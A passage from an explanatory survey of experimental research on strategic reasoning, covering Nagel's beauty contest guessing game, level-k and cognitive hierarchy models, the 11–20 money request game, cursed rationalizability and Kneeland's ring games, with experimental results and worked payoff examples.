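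Deleting dominated choices starts from 100, so with a fraction of 2/3 it predicts clusters at 66.7, 44.4 and 29.6, but choices did not cluster there. With a fraction of 4/3 there is nothing to delete, yet choices still clustered around the steps from 50. So most people seem to have guessed what the others would name and replied to that, without deleting anything. The sessions with a fraction of 1/2 could not have shown this on their own, because halving from 100 gives the same numbers as halving from 50, one step later.

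Two steps of reasoning led to a guess close to the best number, which was around 13.5 when the fraction was 1/2 and around 25 when it was 2/3. In each case, between 25% and 30% of people chose numbers in the two-step band.

The pattern still held in *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (Wang, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), in which 72 students at the University of Virginia played with a fraction of 2/3. Each student proposed a number to a teammate and wrote a message arguing for it, which gave them a reason to explain their thinking. The proposals averaged 36.56, very close to Nagel's 36.73. Judging by the messages, only three students identified the equilibrium and eight used repeated deletion.

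### What repetition did

Numbers fell quickly once people saw results. These are the medians in Nagel's four sessions with a fraction of 2/3.

| Session | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33 | 29 | 14 | 10 |
| 5 | 35 | 17 | 9 | 3 |
| 6 | 28 | 18 | 10 | 8 |
| 7 | 33 | 20 | 12.5 | 8 |

After four rounds, people were close to equilibrium but not at it. Only one person in these sessions ever named a number below 1, whereas with a fraction of 1/2, more than half of the fourth-round numbers were below 1. Just three of the 48 people with that fraction named 0 in the fourth round. Avoiding 0 was sensible because the average was still positive. In two of the three sessions with that fraction, the average rose in the last round while the median fell, because a few people named high numbers.

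With a fraction of 4/3, the best number was 100 from the second round on. The share of people choosing 100 rose from 16% in the second round to 59% in the third and 68% in the fourth. Some who chose other numbers wrote that they were trying to lower the average, or that a split prize was too small to bother with the obvious answer.

People's guesses fell from round to round mainly because they started from a lower average each time, rather than because they learned to reason further ahead. Nagel tested this by counting steps from the previous round's average instead of from 50. Two steps remained the most common choice in six of the seven sessions with fractions of 1/2 and 2/3 in both the second and third rounds. In the last round, two steps were the most common choice in four of these sessions, and three steps were at least as common in the other three. In the fourth round with a fraction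 of 2/3, 48% of people took two steps, 25% took three and under 8% took more.

She found that a simpler account fits better. Each player names some proportion of the last average and, after seeing the result, can tell whether that proportion was too high or too low. Someone who named 40 in the first round chose 0.8 of the starting point of 50. If the target turned out to be 25, the right proportion was 0.5, so next time that player will probably name less than 0.8 of the new average. Among players who had just won nothing, 73% of changes went in the predicted direction, while a rule that people always lower their proportion gets only 58% right. Players who adjust this way are learning from results, as in Nash's mass-action interpretation, and don't need to think about what the others are thinking.

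### Newspaper readers and experts

Nagel's students had about five minutes to think and played for a small prize. In 1997, three newspapers and magazines ran the game with a fraction of 2/3 and gave their readers a week or two. Richard Thaler organised the *Financial Times* contest, whose prize was two business-class tickets to New York or Chicago. Nagel, Bosch-Domènech and colleagues (1999) compared all three contests in *One, Two, (Three), Infinity*.

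| Publication | Entries | Average | Winning number |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Financial Times* (Britain) | 1,476 | 18.91 | 13 |
| *Expansión* (Spain) | 3,696 | 25.47 | 16.99 |
| *Spektrum der Wissenschaft* (Germany) | 2,728 | 22.08 | 14.7 |

The averages were far below Nagel's, but 33 and 22 were again among the most popular choices. The third peak was at the equilibrium, which about 13% of readers chose. No one who wrote in about their reasoning stopped after exactly four steps. People who got past two or three steps reasoned all the way to the equilibrium, hence the paper's title.

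The contests were hard to control. The *Financial Times* illustrated the rules with an example in which 20 won, and this may have lowered the entries. It also allowed only whole numbers, because its lawyer feared that decimals would turn the contest into illegal gambling. An entrant in the Spanish contest emailed friends asking them to submit 100, hoping to profit from a higher average. Yet the British and German entries had almost identical distributions once Nagel and colleagues excluded numbers above 50.

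More time and training both seem to make people more likely to choose 0. When economics students in Barcelona had a week to reply, about 7% chose 0, while none of the Bonn students did. In groups of game theory students and professional economists, between 20% and 40% chose 0, and in two of these groups the median was close to 0.

An early French magazine contest also drew skilled players. *Nagel's guessing/beauty contest game* (2009), a post on the economist Alvin Roth's blog, describes how readers picked a whole number up to a billion. They had all solved a series of puzzles to qualify and knew that the others had too. The winning target was just under 90 million, or 9 on a scale of 0 to 100. Skill at other games may not help as much. The roughly 6,000 chess players in a contest described in ChessBase's *6000 chess players took part in our beauty contest* averaged 32.2, not far below Nagel's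 students.

### Why 0 usually loses

Readers in the German contest were asked to explain their choice. Nagel and colleagues drew a random sample of 50 readers who had described the whole chain of reasoning down to 0. Of these, 21 chose a number from 0 to 1. The other 29 chose a higher number, usually below 10.

They were right not to name 0, but most of their numbers were too low. The winning number was 14.7. In Nagel's sessions with a fraction of 2/3, a player naming 0 would have missed the target by more than 20. Naming 0, the equilibrium strategy, is a best reply only when the others name 0 too, and a few people who name higher numbers are enough to make another choice better. If 90 people out of 100 name 0 and the other ten average 50, the overall average is 5 and the target is 3.3. At best, the 90 share the prize, while a player who had named 3 instead would have won it alone.

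So a rational player who expects some of the others not to reason as she does should choose a number away from the equilibrium, and the more she knows about them, the better she can judge how far away. Twenty-one German readers tested the game on friends, relatives or school classes before entering. Half of them chose a number between 12 and 17, compared with 14% of all entrants, and that range included the winning number in all three contests. One reader ran his own contest online with 150 people, found that 14.81 won, and submitted 14.2, which nearly took the prize. His advantage came from evidence about how people play, which he could not have worked out from the rules alone.

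Nagel and colleagues suggest that those who named 0 wrongly assumed that other people reason as they do. If so, some people play the equilibrium because they misjudge their opponents, and judging opponents well leads some others to make choices that look irrational.

Nash required that a prediction for rational players remain correct even if the players know it. An accurate prediction of first-time play in this game fails this requirement. If everyone in Nagel's sessions had known that the average would be 36.7, they would all have named about 24.5, making the prediction false. The prediction of 0 meets the requirement but is wrong for first-time players.

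### With two players, the lower number wins

A player may name 22 because she can't think any further, or because she has thought much further but expects the others to name 33. Grosskopf and Nagel (2007), in *Rational Reasoning or Adaptive Behavior?*, tried to rule out the second explanation by having only two people play.

With two players, the lower number always wins. If one player names 10 and the other 90, the average is 50 and the target is 33.3, which is 23.3 away from the lower number and 56.7 from the higher. The target is always a third of the sum of the two numbers, so it is closer to the lower one. Naming 0 therefore wins or ties whatever the opponent does, and it is the best choice even for a player who expects her opponent to reason badly. This is in effect Machina's game, with 0 as the lowest number.

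Of the 132 students at Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona who started with this version, only 13 named 0 in the first round, and 28 named numbers above 50. The prize was small, about a dollar or less per round. But *The two-person beauty contest* (Grosskopf and Nagel, 2008) found that a large majority of a more sophisticated group also did not name 0.

The students then played nine more rounds with the same partner. How much they learned depended on the feedback they got. Of those told their partner's number after each round, 25 of 34 chose 0 in the tenth round, compared with 12 of 46 who were told only whether they had won and 13 of 52 who were told nothing. Even in the best-informed group, the median reached 0 only in the later rounds. Some students' comments showed little reasoning. One explained his last-round choice of 17 by saying that it was a special day in his life.

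Grosskopf and Nagel also had students switch between versions. Those who went from the two-person game to a group game raised their numbers, which could mean they understood why 0 wins with two players but doubted the other players in a group. But students who went from the group game to the two-person game also raised their numbers, and no reasoning could justify that. Grosskopf and Nagel conclude that people mostly miss the equilibrium because of limits in their own reasoning, and that they reach it by copying and adjusting.

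Other experimenters blame the presentation. When they recast the two-person game as an equivalent but more familiar one, people did choose the dominant strategy, which suggests that many participants had not grasped how their numbers determined who won. Seeing that the lower number always wins with two players also takes a little algebra, and a person who misses it could still follow a chain of "they will think that I think" in a larger group. The two-person experiment is good evidence that people don't look for dominant strategies, but it doesn't show exactly why they stop after two steps in a larger group.

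### The level-k model

Nagel's steps became the level-k model, which Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson developed in the same years from games with small payoff tables. The usual assumption is that the unstrategic players at level 0, written L0, pick at random. L1 players reply to them, L2 players to L1, and so on. In a large guessing game with fraction p, L0 averages 50 and a player at level k names

50 × p^k.

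With p = 2/3, this gives 33.3 for L1, 22.2 for L2 and 14.8 for L3. The calculation ignores the player's own effect on the average. In a group of 16, the exact best reply to others who average 50 is 32.6, but Nagel found no sign that anyone worked this out.

In the model, every player above level 0 is rational, because they play a best reply to what they expect others to do. Their only error is to assume that everyone else reasons exactly one step less than they do. Level-0 players need not exist. They may be only an assumption from which other players start reasoning.

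Deletion can produce the same numbers, though. Suppose a player rules out everything above 66.7 and considers the remaining numbers equally likely. She expects an average of 33.3 and names 22.2, like an L2 player. The same holds at every step, so we can't tell from the guesses whether people iterate best replies or delete a few rounds and then stop.

Costa-Gomes and Crawford's experiment, in which people played 16 different two-person games without feedback, was designed to separate the two. Each player has her own range of permitted numbers and her own fraction, and earns more the closer her number is to that fraction of her opponent's. In one game, Ann must name a number from 100 to 900 and aims for 1.5 times Bob's number. He must name one from 300 to 500 and aims for 0.7 times hers. (The names are additions.) Crawford gives what each rule implies for a player in Ann's position:

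| Rule | Reasoning | Ann's number |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Bob averages 400 | 600 |
| L2 | Bob expects 500 from Ann and names 350 | 525 |
| L3 | Bob expects 600 from Ann and names 420 | 630 |
| Delete one round | Bob has no dominated numbers, so he averages 400 | 600 |
| Delete two rounds | Bob names at least 315, so he averages 407.5 | 611.25 |
| Equilibrium | Bob names 500 | 750 |

In this game, it takes 22 rounds of deletion to reach the equilibrium. L2 and one round of deletion led to the same guess in Nagel's game, but here the guesses they produce differ by 75. Over 16 games, each rule produces a pattern of guesses that someone following another rule would be very unlikely to match by chance.

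Of the 88 people in the main experiment, 43 named the number that one rule implied, to within half a unit, in at least seven games. Twenty of them followed L1, twelve L2, three L3 and eight equilibrium, though Crawford has since questioned whether the last eight reasoned that way. Almost nobody reasoned by deleting dominated numbers. The other 45 were harder to classify, but most of them rarely chose dominated numbers, and statistical estimates put them in roughly the same proportions. Crawford concludes that people's guesses survive a few rounds of deletion only as a side effect of responding to a simple model of the other player.

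The level-k model fits the two-person version of Nagel's game badly. Against an opponent who picks at random, naming 33 wins about two thirds of the time and naming 0 always wins, so L1 and every level above it should name 0. The model therefore implies that the 90% of students who did not name 0 were all at level 0. More likely, many of them predicted an average and took two thirds of it, without noticing that their own number made up half of that average. In large groups this habit is close to a best reply, and the model describes it well.

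### The cognitive hierarchy model

It seems odd that an L3 player should expect everyone else to be at L2. Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong proposed an alternative in 2004, the cognitive hierarchy model, in which each player expects a mixture of all the levels below her own. The share of players at level k follows a Poisson distribution,

f(k) = e^(−τ) × τ^k / k!,

where τ (tau) is the average level. A level-k player knows the relative sizes of the lower levels but overlooks anyone at her own level or above. She thinks that the share of players at a lower level h is f(h) divided by f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k − 1).

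Estimates of τ are often close to 1.5. At that value, level 0 makes up 22% of the population and level 1 makes up 33%. A level-2 player believes that everyone else belongs to one of these two groups, in the ratio 40 to 60. In the guessing game, she expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and names two-thirds of that, 26.7. A level-3 player believes that the others are 28% level 0, 41% level 1 and 31% level 2, so she expects an average of 35.9 and names 23.9.

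| Level | Share of players (τ = 1.5) | Cognitive hierarchy | Level-k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | Random, averaging 50 | Random, averaging 50 |
| 1 | 33% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 26.7 | 22.2 |
| 3 | 13% | 23.9 | 14.8 |
| 4 | 5% | 22.8 | 9.9 |

The predicted average for the whole group is 33.5, which makes the target 22.3. Both are fairly close to the average of 36.7 and target of 24.5 in Nagel's sessions. The newspaper contests had averages between 19 and 25, and fitting them takes a higher τ, so a single value of τ doesn't describe everyone.

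The models differ most in what they imply about very deep thinkers. In the level-k model, a level-10 player names 0.9 and loses. In the cognitive hierarchy model, the guesses of higher-level players settle at 22.3, exactly the target, because players who take more levels into account have a more accurate picture of the others. The deepest thinkers therefore win by guessing well above the equilibrium.

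Crawford, who helped to develop the level-k model, thinks that it and the cognitive hierarchy model fit the evidence about equally well, but he prefers his own. He considers 22% far too high a share for level 0, since estimates that allow for ordinary errors usually put it at zero. He also objects that a player in the cognitive hierarchy model can't work out her choice without knowing τ, which depends on how deeply other people think and isn't in the rules of the game. A level-k player needs only the rules and an idea of what someone would do without thinking.

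## The 11–20 game: where the reasoning starts

Level-k calculations for the guessing game start from 50 because they assume that someone who isn't thinking strategically picks a number at random. If that assumption is wrong, every later step changes too, and a guess of 22 no longer means two steps of reasoning. Arad and Rubinstein (2012) tried to remove this doubt in *The 11–20 Money Request Game* with a game whose starting point seems obvious.

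### The game and its equilibrium

Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets an extra 20 shekels. If one asks for 19 and the other for 20, the first gets 39 and the second gets 20.

The best reply to any request above 11 is to ask for one shekel less, because the bonus is worth more than anything given up to win it. Nobody can ask for less than 11, so the best reply to 11 is 20. Two players can't each ask for one less than the other, and the best reply to 20 is 19, not 11, so the game has no equilibrium in which both players choose a single number with certainty.

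In the mixed equilibrium, every request a player sometimes makes must give her the same average payoff. Asking for 20 pays 20 for certain. Asking for 19 pays 19 plus 20 times the chance that the opponent asks for 20, so that chance must be 5% for the two requests to pay the same. By the same reasoning, the opponent must ask for 19 with probability 10%, 18 with 15%, 17 with 20% and 16 with 25%. The remaining 25% is the probability of asking for 15. Asking for 14 would pay only 19 on average, so neither player asks for 14 or less. Both players average 20, which each could guarantee by asking for 20 without reasoning about the opponent.

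### Why the starting point seems clear

A player who wants money and ignores the opponent will ask for 20, so a level-1 player asks for 19. Level 1 would also ask for 19 if level-0 players picked at random, because that request would pay 21 on average. Level 2 then asks for 18 and level 3 for 17.

The steps also hold when a player is somewhat unsure about the opponent. Suppose a level-2 player thinks the opponent will ask for 19 with probability p and otherwise for 20. Asking for 18 pays 18 + 20p on average and asking for 19 pays 19 + 20(1 − p), so 18 is better whenever p is above 52.5%. In the guessing game, by contrast, any change in what a player expects changes her best number.

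There are few other ways to approach the game. Players have no dominated requests to eliminate and no pure-strategy equilibrium to aim for. Winning the bonus takes nothing from the opponent, so concern for the other player gives no reason to hold back.

### What students asked for

Arad and Rubinstein asked 108 economics students at Tel Aviv University, none of whom had studied game theory, to play the game once and then explain their choice. Other students played one of two variants. In the cycle version, a player who asks for 20 also wins the bonus if the opponent asks for 11, which makes 20 slightly more attractive. In the costless version, asking for 20 pays 20, and any other number pays 17, plus the bonus if it is one below the opponent's, so asking for 18 or 17 instead of 19 does not lower the guaranteed payment.

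The cycle version has the same equilibrium as the basic game, because nobody asks for 11 in that equilibrium. In the costless version, asking for any number below 20 means giving up the same 3 shekels, so in equilibrium players choose each number from 15 to 20 with probability 15% and choose 14 with probability 10%. The table gives percentages.

| Request | Equilibrium, basic and cycle | Basic (108 people) | Cycle (72) | Equilibrium, costless | Costless (53) |
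|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 6 | 13 | 15 | 15 |
| 19 | 10 | 12 | 47 | 15 | 40 |
| 18 | 15 | 30 | 22 | 15 | 21 |
| 17 | 20 | 32 | 10 | 15 | 9 |
| 16 | 25 | 6 | 4 | 15 | 4 |
| 15 | 25 | 1 | 0 | 15 | 4 |
| 14 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 10 | 4 |
| 11 to 13 | 0 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

In the basic game, 74% of students asked for 17, 18 or 19, compared with 45% in equilibrium. Most of them explained their choice in level-k terms, for example by saying that many people would expect a request of 20 and so ask for 19. Students who asked for less than 17 mostly said they had guessed. Only one explained 16 as a fourth step of reasoning, and nobody explained a lower request as the result of more steps.

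Some students would have earned more by reasoning further. Against the actual requests, a request for 17 earned 23 on average and a request for 16 earned 22.4, while requests for 18 and 19 earned little more than 20. Players stopped even earlier in the version where further steps were free, which suggests that the cost of another step was not why they stopped.

The cycle version makes it harder to infer a person's depth of reasoning from their choice. Its small addition to the payoff of 20 raised the share asking for 19 from 12% to 47% and cut the share asking for 17 from 32% to 10%. Arad and Rubinstein think players expected more people to choose 20 and responded to that. If so, a player's level depends on what they expect of others as well as how far they can think. Even in the basic game, which they designed to prompt level-k reasoning, their best-fitting model has players choosing at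 random 32% of the time.

### Rearranging the boxes

Goeree, Louis and Zhang (2016), in *Noisy Introspection in the “11–20” Game*, noticed that requests of 17, 18 and 19 all paid more than 20 on average in Arad and Rubinstein's data. A model in which people choose better-paying requests more often would also predict these choices. To tell the explanations apart, they put the ten amounts in a row of boxes and gave the bonus to a player who chose the box immediately to the left of the opponent's. With the amounts increasing from left to right, this is the original game, and students in Zurich played it much as those in Tel Aviv had.

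The extreme version orders the boxes 19, 18, 17 and so on down to 11, with 20 still at the right-hand end. If level-0 players take 20, level 1 should take the box to the left of 20, which is now 11, and collect 31 with the bonus. Level 2 should take 12, level 3 should take 13, and so on up to level 9, which should take 19. In equilibrium, players choose 20 with 45% probability, 11 with 40% and 12 with 15%. But people's choices clustered on 19 and 20.

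Undercutting 20 now means giving up 9 points, which is worthwhile only if the opponent takes 20 more than 45% of the time. Taking 19 means giving up 1 point, which is worthwhile if there is more than a 5% chance that the opponent takes 18. Someone who expects the other player to be a little unpredictable will therefore find 19 attractive.

Goeree and colleagues describe this with a model called noisy introspection. A player chooses option a with a probability proportional to

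e^(π(a)/μ),

where π(a) is the option's expected payoff and μ is the amount of noise. With μ near 0 she nearly always plays a best reply, and with a very large μ she picks at random. Level 0 picks at random, level 1 replies noisily to that, and level 2 replies noisily to level 1's noisy choices. In the standard level-k model, by contrast, players may make errors but do not expect others to make them.

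With their estimate of μ, about 1.86, level 1 picks 19 about a third of the time in both arrangements, because every box except 20 has the same 10% chance of winning the bonus against a random opponent. Level 2 picks 18 about 61% of the time in the original order and 19 about 62% of the time in the extreme order, where the standard model assigns 19 to level 9.

They estimated each model from the original order and used it to predict choices in five other games, on a scale where random choice scores 0% and the actual frequencies score 100%. Noisy introspection scored 81%. Quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose better options more often and are right about how often others do, scored 79%. Four versions of level-k, which differed in their level-0 rule and their treatment of errors, scored between 17% and 60%. If level 0 chooses at random, level-k correctly predicts the two most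 popular choices in the extreme version, since level 1 takes 19 and level 2 takes 20 because there is no box to the left of 19. But the two versions with a random level 0 scored only 39% and 49% overall.

People's stated expectations also count against the standard model. Each student estimated how many of the 23 others in the session would choose each box. Nobody in the 11–20 sessions expected all 23 to choose the same box, and most spread their estimates over three to seven boxes. But neither of the two best models, noisy introspection and quantal response equilibrium, described individuals well. About 27% of people made the same choice all three times they played a game, whereas noisy introspection predicted 17% and quantal response equilibrium 6%.

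### Reading players' messages

Researchers can also find the starting point by getting people to reveal it. *Out of your mind* (Burchardi and Penczynski, 2014) introduced the team messages that Wang and colleagues used in the guessing game. Two anonymous teammates shared their earnings. They sent each other a proposal and a message, then each made a final decision, and the computer picked one of the two for the team. The message was therefore a player's only chance to influence the partner.

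Burchardi and Penczynski used the guessing game with a fraction of 2/3. They reported that the starting points in the messages did not differ significantly from 50, and that almost 60% of players who reasoned strategically started from exactly 50. They also estimated that about a third of participants did not reason strategically, so level-0 players were present in their data as well as in other players' assumptions.

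Wang and colleagues repeated this experiment with their Virginia students and added the extreme 11–20 game. Research assistants first read the messages without seeing the proposed numbers and recorded where each player's reasoning began. In the guessing game, 35 of the 72 students gave a starting point, which averaged 57.6, close to the 55.3 that Wang and colleagues calculate from the original data. The 11 students they classified as level 0 proposed 49.8 on average. The starting points and these proposals did not differ significantly, and Wang and colleagues conclude that people's beliefs about unstrategic players match what those players do. But with only 11 such players, the test could have missed a fairly large difference.

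In the extreme 11–20 game, beliefs and behaviour did differ. The 21 starting points players stated put 70% of the weight on 20, but only 12 of the 31 students classified as level 0 (39%) proposed it. Eight of the others proposed 19, and the rest ranged from 18 down to 12. Wang and colleagues point out that 19 is the best reply to these actual level-0 proposals and 20 is the best reply to 19. The two most popular choices, 19 and 20, would then belong to levels 1 and 2, and no level 9 would be needed to explain them.

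This would explain the choices if players knew how level-0 players behave, but their messages suggest that they did not. Someone who thinks the opponent has a 70% chance of taking 20 expects 25 points from the box holding 11, but few people chose it. The messages suggest a simpler motive, since 34 of the 47 students who proposed 19 or 20 mentioned securing a safe payoff. The number classified as level 0 also nearly tripled, from 11 in the guessing game to 31 here, although the same people played both. So the share of unstrategic players seems to depend on the game, and on how good a payoff it offers to people who don't think about the opponent.

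### Carrying a starting point from game to game

A level-k model can predict behaviour in a new game only if its level-0 rule does not come from data on that game. Hargreaves Heap, Rojo Arjona and Sugden (2014), in *How Portable Is Level-0 Behavior?*, tested whether one level-0 rule could apply to several games. Players saw a row of four or eight boxes in which one stood out, such as "love" beside "hate", "detest" and "dislike". In one game both players won if they chose the same box, and in another both won if they chose different boxes. In the third, the seeker won if both chose the same box, and the hider won if they chose different ones.

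The boxes differ only in their labels, so a player who ignores strategy should choose the same way in every game. When people tried to match, 79% chose the odd one out with four boxes and 76% with eight. According to level-k theory, level-0 players must therefore favour the odd one out. The theory then implies the following choices in the other roles.

| Role | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
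|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trying to differ | Avoid | Choose | Avoid | Choose |
| Hider | Avoid | Avoid | Choose | Choose |
| Seeker | Choose | Avoid | Avoid | Choose |

At every level, at least one of the three roles chooses the odd one out. Whatever the mix of levels, the odd one out should therefore attract at least a third of choices on average across the roles, or at least 31% with four boxes and 28% with eight after allowing for errors. It attracted 22% and 16%. The prediction assumes that the mix of levels is the same in each role, but modest differences between roles are unlikely to explain the shortfall, because each role chooses the odd one out at two of the four levels.

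Hargreaves Heap and colleagues conclude that level-0 behaviour would have to depend on whether a player is matching, hiding or seeking. That is awkward for the theory, because a player who takes account of her role is already thinking strategically. In 2007, Crawford and Iriberri had used a level-k model to explain a puzzling pattern in earlier hide-and-seek data. Hargreaves Heap and colleagues reply that versions of that model could have produced 7 of the 18 patterns the data might have shown, so its success is weak evidence.

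Wolff (2021) suggests that people in such games may not be replying to a level-0 player. Their choices among labelled options closely resembled people's bets on the same options in a lottery with no opponent, and he found no sign that anyone played a best reply to such choices.

### An error in each inference

In *Cursed Rationalizability*, Cohen and Li (2026) propose a theory of first-time play that has no level-0 player and applies to games in which some players know things that others don't. The name comes from the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the prize's value and should have allowed for this. A "cursed" player correctly predicts how often opponents will take each action but ignores what those actions reveal about what the opponents know.

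In their example, a project's prospects are good with probability 3/4 and bad with probability 1/4. The first player knows which, and gains from taking part only if they are good. The second player doesn't know and must decide whether to enter. Her payoff is 0 if she stays out, and her payoffs from entering are as follows.

| | Good prospects | Bad prospects |
|---|---|---|
| First player takes part | 1 | 1 |
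| First player stays away | −1 | −5 |

A careful second player realises that the first player stays away only when prospects are bad. Entering is then worth 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × (−5) = −1/2, so she stays out. A cursed player also expects the first player to take part three times in four, but she treats that choice as unrelated to the prospects. She thinks entering is worth 3/4 × (−1) + 1/4 × (−5) = −2 if the first player stays away, and therefore 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × (−2) = 1/4 overall, so she enters.

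Cohen and Li apply iterated deletion to players of this kind, removing each choice that is not a cursed reply to any belief about the remaining choices. In the example, after the first round the first player takes part exactly when prospects are good, but both of the second player's choices remain. The second round removes staying out, and entering survives every later round. A level-1 player who thinks the first player's choice is unrelated to the prospects enters only if she gives him at least a 2/3 chance of taking part, so she stays out if she expects him to choose at random. A level-2 player makes the correct inference and stays out whatever the starting belief. In level-k theory, the mistake is in the starting belief, so deeper reasoning removes it, but a cursed player repeats it at every step.

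Cursed rationalizability can't replace the starting point in the 11–20 game. Neither player has private information, so the theory is the same as ordinary rationalizability, which rules out nothing here because every request from 11 to 20 is the best reply to some other request. The theory is also too permissive in some games with private information. For example, if a seller might reject every offer, a buyer can justify any bid. Cohen and Li therefore add a first round in which players give some probability to every choice their opponents could make, much as Bernheim did for the game of naming the lower number. With that addition, the theory correctly predicts whether buyers bid too much or too little in experiments where only the seller knows the value of the company for sale.

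## Ring games: why the reasoning stops

To count a person's steps of reasoning in the guessing game or the 11–20 game, researchers have to assume where the person starts. Kneeland (2015), in *Identifying Higher-Order Rationality*, avoided this by using ring games, in which each player's payoff depends on the choice of one neighbour. She measured people's order of rationality by how their choices changed between games that differed only in one player's payoffs. A first-order rational player plays a best reply to what she expects others to do. A second-order rational player also believes that others are rational, and each further order adds another layer of belief.

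### How a ring reveals a person's order

An invented ring game illustrates the method. Ann, Ben and Cara each choose Red or Blue. Ann's payoff depends on her own choice and Ben's, Ben's on his own and Cara's, and Cara's on her own and Ann's, which closes the ring. The game has two versions, which differ only in Cara's payoffs.

| Choice | Neighbour chooses Red | Neighbour chooses Blue |
|---|---|---|
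| Ann: Red | 0 | 15 |
| Ann: Blue | 10 | 5 |
| Ben: Red | 15 | 5 |
| Ben: Blue | 0 | 10 |
| Cara, version 1: Red | 12 | 10 |
| Cara, version 1: Blue | 8 | 6 |
| Cara, version 2: Red | 8 | 6 |
| Cara, version 2: Blue | 12 | 10 |

Cara has a dominant choice, which is Red in version 1 and Blue in version 2. Ben does best by matching Cara, so if he believes she is rational, he also switches from Red to Blue. Ann does best by differing from Ben. If she believes that he is rational and that he believes Cara is, she switches from Blue to Red.

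Now suppose one person plays all three roles in both versions, without feedback. The roles in which she changes her choice reveal her order.

| Order of rationality | As Cara | As Ben | As Ann |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Changes | Same | Same |
| Second | Changes | Changes | Same |
| Third or higher | Changes | Changes | Changes |

When a person who is only first-order rational plays as Ben, she doesn't derive her expectation about Cara from Cara's payoffs. Ben's own payoffs are the same in both versions, so she has no reason to change her choice. When a person who is only second-order rational plays as Ann, she expects Ben to reply sensibly to whatever he expects of Cara, but she hasn't worked out what he expects. Ben's payoffs haven't changed, so she also makes the same choice in both versions.

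Kneeland's rings had four players, so she could test for rationality up to the fourth order. She found that 93% of people were at least first-order rational, 71% at least second-order, 44% at least third-order and 22% at least fourth-order. Roughly a quarter of people therefore stopped at each of the first three orders. Kneeland's subjects reasoned much more deeply than those in Nagel's guessing game, where at most 10% went three or more steps.

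### Doubts about the measurement

Kneeland's method relies on an exclusion restriction, the assumption that people don't react to payoff changes further along the ring than their order of rationality reaches. Someone who changes her choice for no particular reason violates it. *Higher Orders of Rationality and the Structure of Games* (Cerigioni, Germano and colleagues, 2021) reports that Lim and Xiong tested the assumption in 2016 by having people play Kneeland's ring games several times, and that up to 77% of them changed at least one choice they should have repeated.

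This may be less serious than it sounds, because "at least one" is a strict standard when people make many choices. Someone with a 17% chance of changing each of eight repeated choices will change at least one 77% of the time. But a 17% error rate still matters, because a random change can look like a reaction to Cara's payoffs, which makes a person's order look too high, and a slip in the other direction makes it look too low.

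Cerigioni and colleagues dropped the restriction and gave each person the highest order consistent with all of their choices. They also looked at how the structure of a game affects the result. In the guessing game, a player makes one choice, so an experimenter can't check whether she took the earlier steps. Naming 17 is consistent with fourth-order rationality, but a player may also choose it for an unrelated reason, such as her birthday. A ring tests every step separately, so it is harder to pass by luck. But it also makes the chain of reasoning visible. Each player has only one neighbour to think about, which may lead people through steps they would not have taken by themselves.

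Cerigioni and colleagues designed a two-player game, the e-ring game, to hide the chain. Each player receives one or two messages, and the second player gets either the same number as the first or one more. Payoffs depend on how many messages a player has received. If the first player has two messages, she has a dominant choice. If the second player has two, he thinks it equally likely that she has one or two, so he has to consider both possibilities. If she has one, she must also consider that he could have one or two. If he has one, he knows that she has one as well, and he comes last in the chain. The game tests the same four orders as Kneeland's ring, but players can't simply follow a line of neighbours.

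In a 2018 experiment, 229 engineering students in Madrid made eight choices in ring games and eight in e-ring games, and also played guessing games and games with ordinary payoff tables. Fifty-two students were classified as first-order or below in both the ring and e-ring games. Of these, 85% counted as second-order or higher in a guessing game with a fraction of 2/3, but only 38% did when the fraction was 1/3.

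The level-k model probably explains this difference. When the fraction is 2/3, a level-1 player names 33, which survives two rounds of deletion, so she counts as second-order rational even though she expects the others to choose at random. When the fraction is 1/3, the same reasoning leads her to name 17, but only numbers up to 11 survive two rounds, so she counts as first-order rational.

The ring games also seem to raise people's scores. Of 48 students who reached at most the first order in at least two of the other games, ten scored at the fourth order in the ring games and four did in the e-ring games. Students who played the ring games first also averaged about 10% higher in the e-ring games than students who played the e-ring games first. Kneeland's figure of 22% at the fourth order may therefore overestimate how many people reason that far when the game doesn't lay out the steps for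 them.

### Unable to go on, or unwilling to trust

A low measured order, like a guess of 22 in the guessing game, can come from limited ability or from doubt that the others are rational. In the small ring, Ben should choose Red whenever he thinks Cara is more than 25% likely to choose Red. Suppose he studies her payoffs in version 2 and decides that she is 70% likely to make her dominant choice, Blue. He still chooses Red, as he does in version 1, so his choices match those of someone who never looked at her payoffs.

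In *Bounded Reasoning*, Friedenberg, Kets and Kneeland (2016) found that a third option can separate these explanations. In their example, a player chooses A, B or C and earns the following payoffs.

| | Opponent chooses A | Opponent chooses B | Opponent chooses C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 14 | 8 |
| B | 16 | 2 | 18 |
| C | 0 | 16 | 16 |

The opponent's dominant choice is A in version 1 and C in version 2, so a player who is sure the opponent is rational chooses A in version 1 and B in version 2. A player who thinks the opponent has no method for playing the game expects the same behaviour in both versions, and so makes the same choice twice.

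Suppose a player is 80% sure that the opponent is rational, but thinks there is a 20% chance that the opponent picks the option that could pay 6 because 6 is a lucky number. That option is C in version 1 and B in version 2. In version 1, A has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 8 = 17.6, more than B or C. In version 2, C has an expected payoff of 16, compared with 14.8 for B and 9.2 for A. She therefore chooses A in version 1 and C in version 2. Her choice changes with the opponent's payoffs, so she must have thought about them, but her choices differ from those she would make if she were certain the opponent was rational.

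Friedenberg and colleagues applied this idea to Kneeland's data. For each person, they compared how many layers deep the person could think about players who have some method for playing with how many layers deep the person took those players to be rational. They found that 38% of people reasoned at least four layers deep about others' methods, and just over half of these people assumed rationality for fewer layers. This gap was much rarer among people who reasoned only two or three layers deep about methods. The figures imply a gap for about three people in ten overall.

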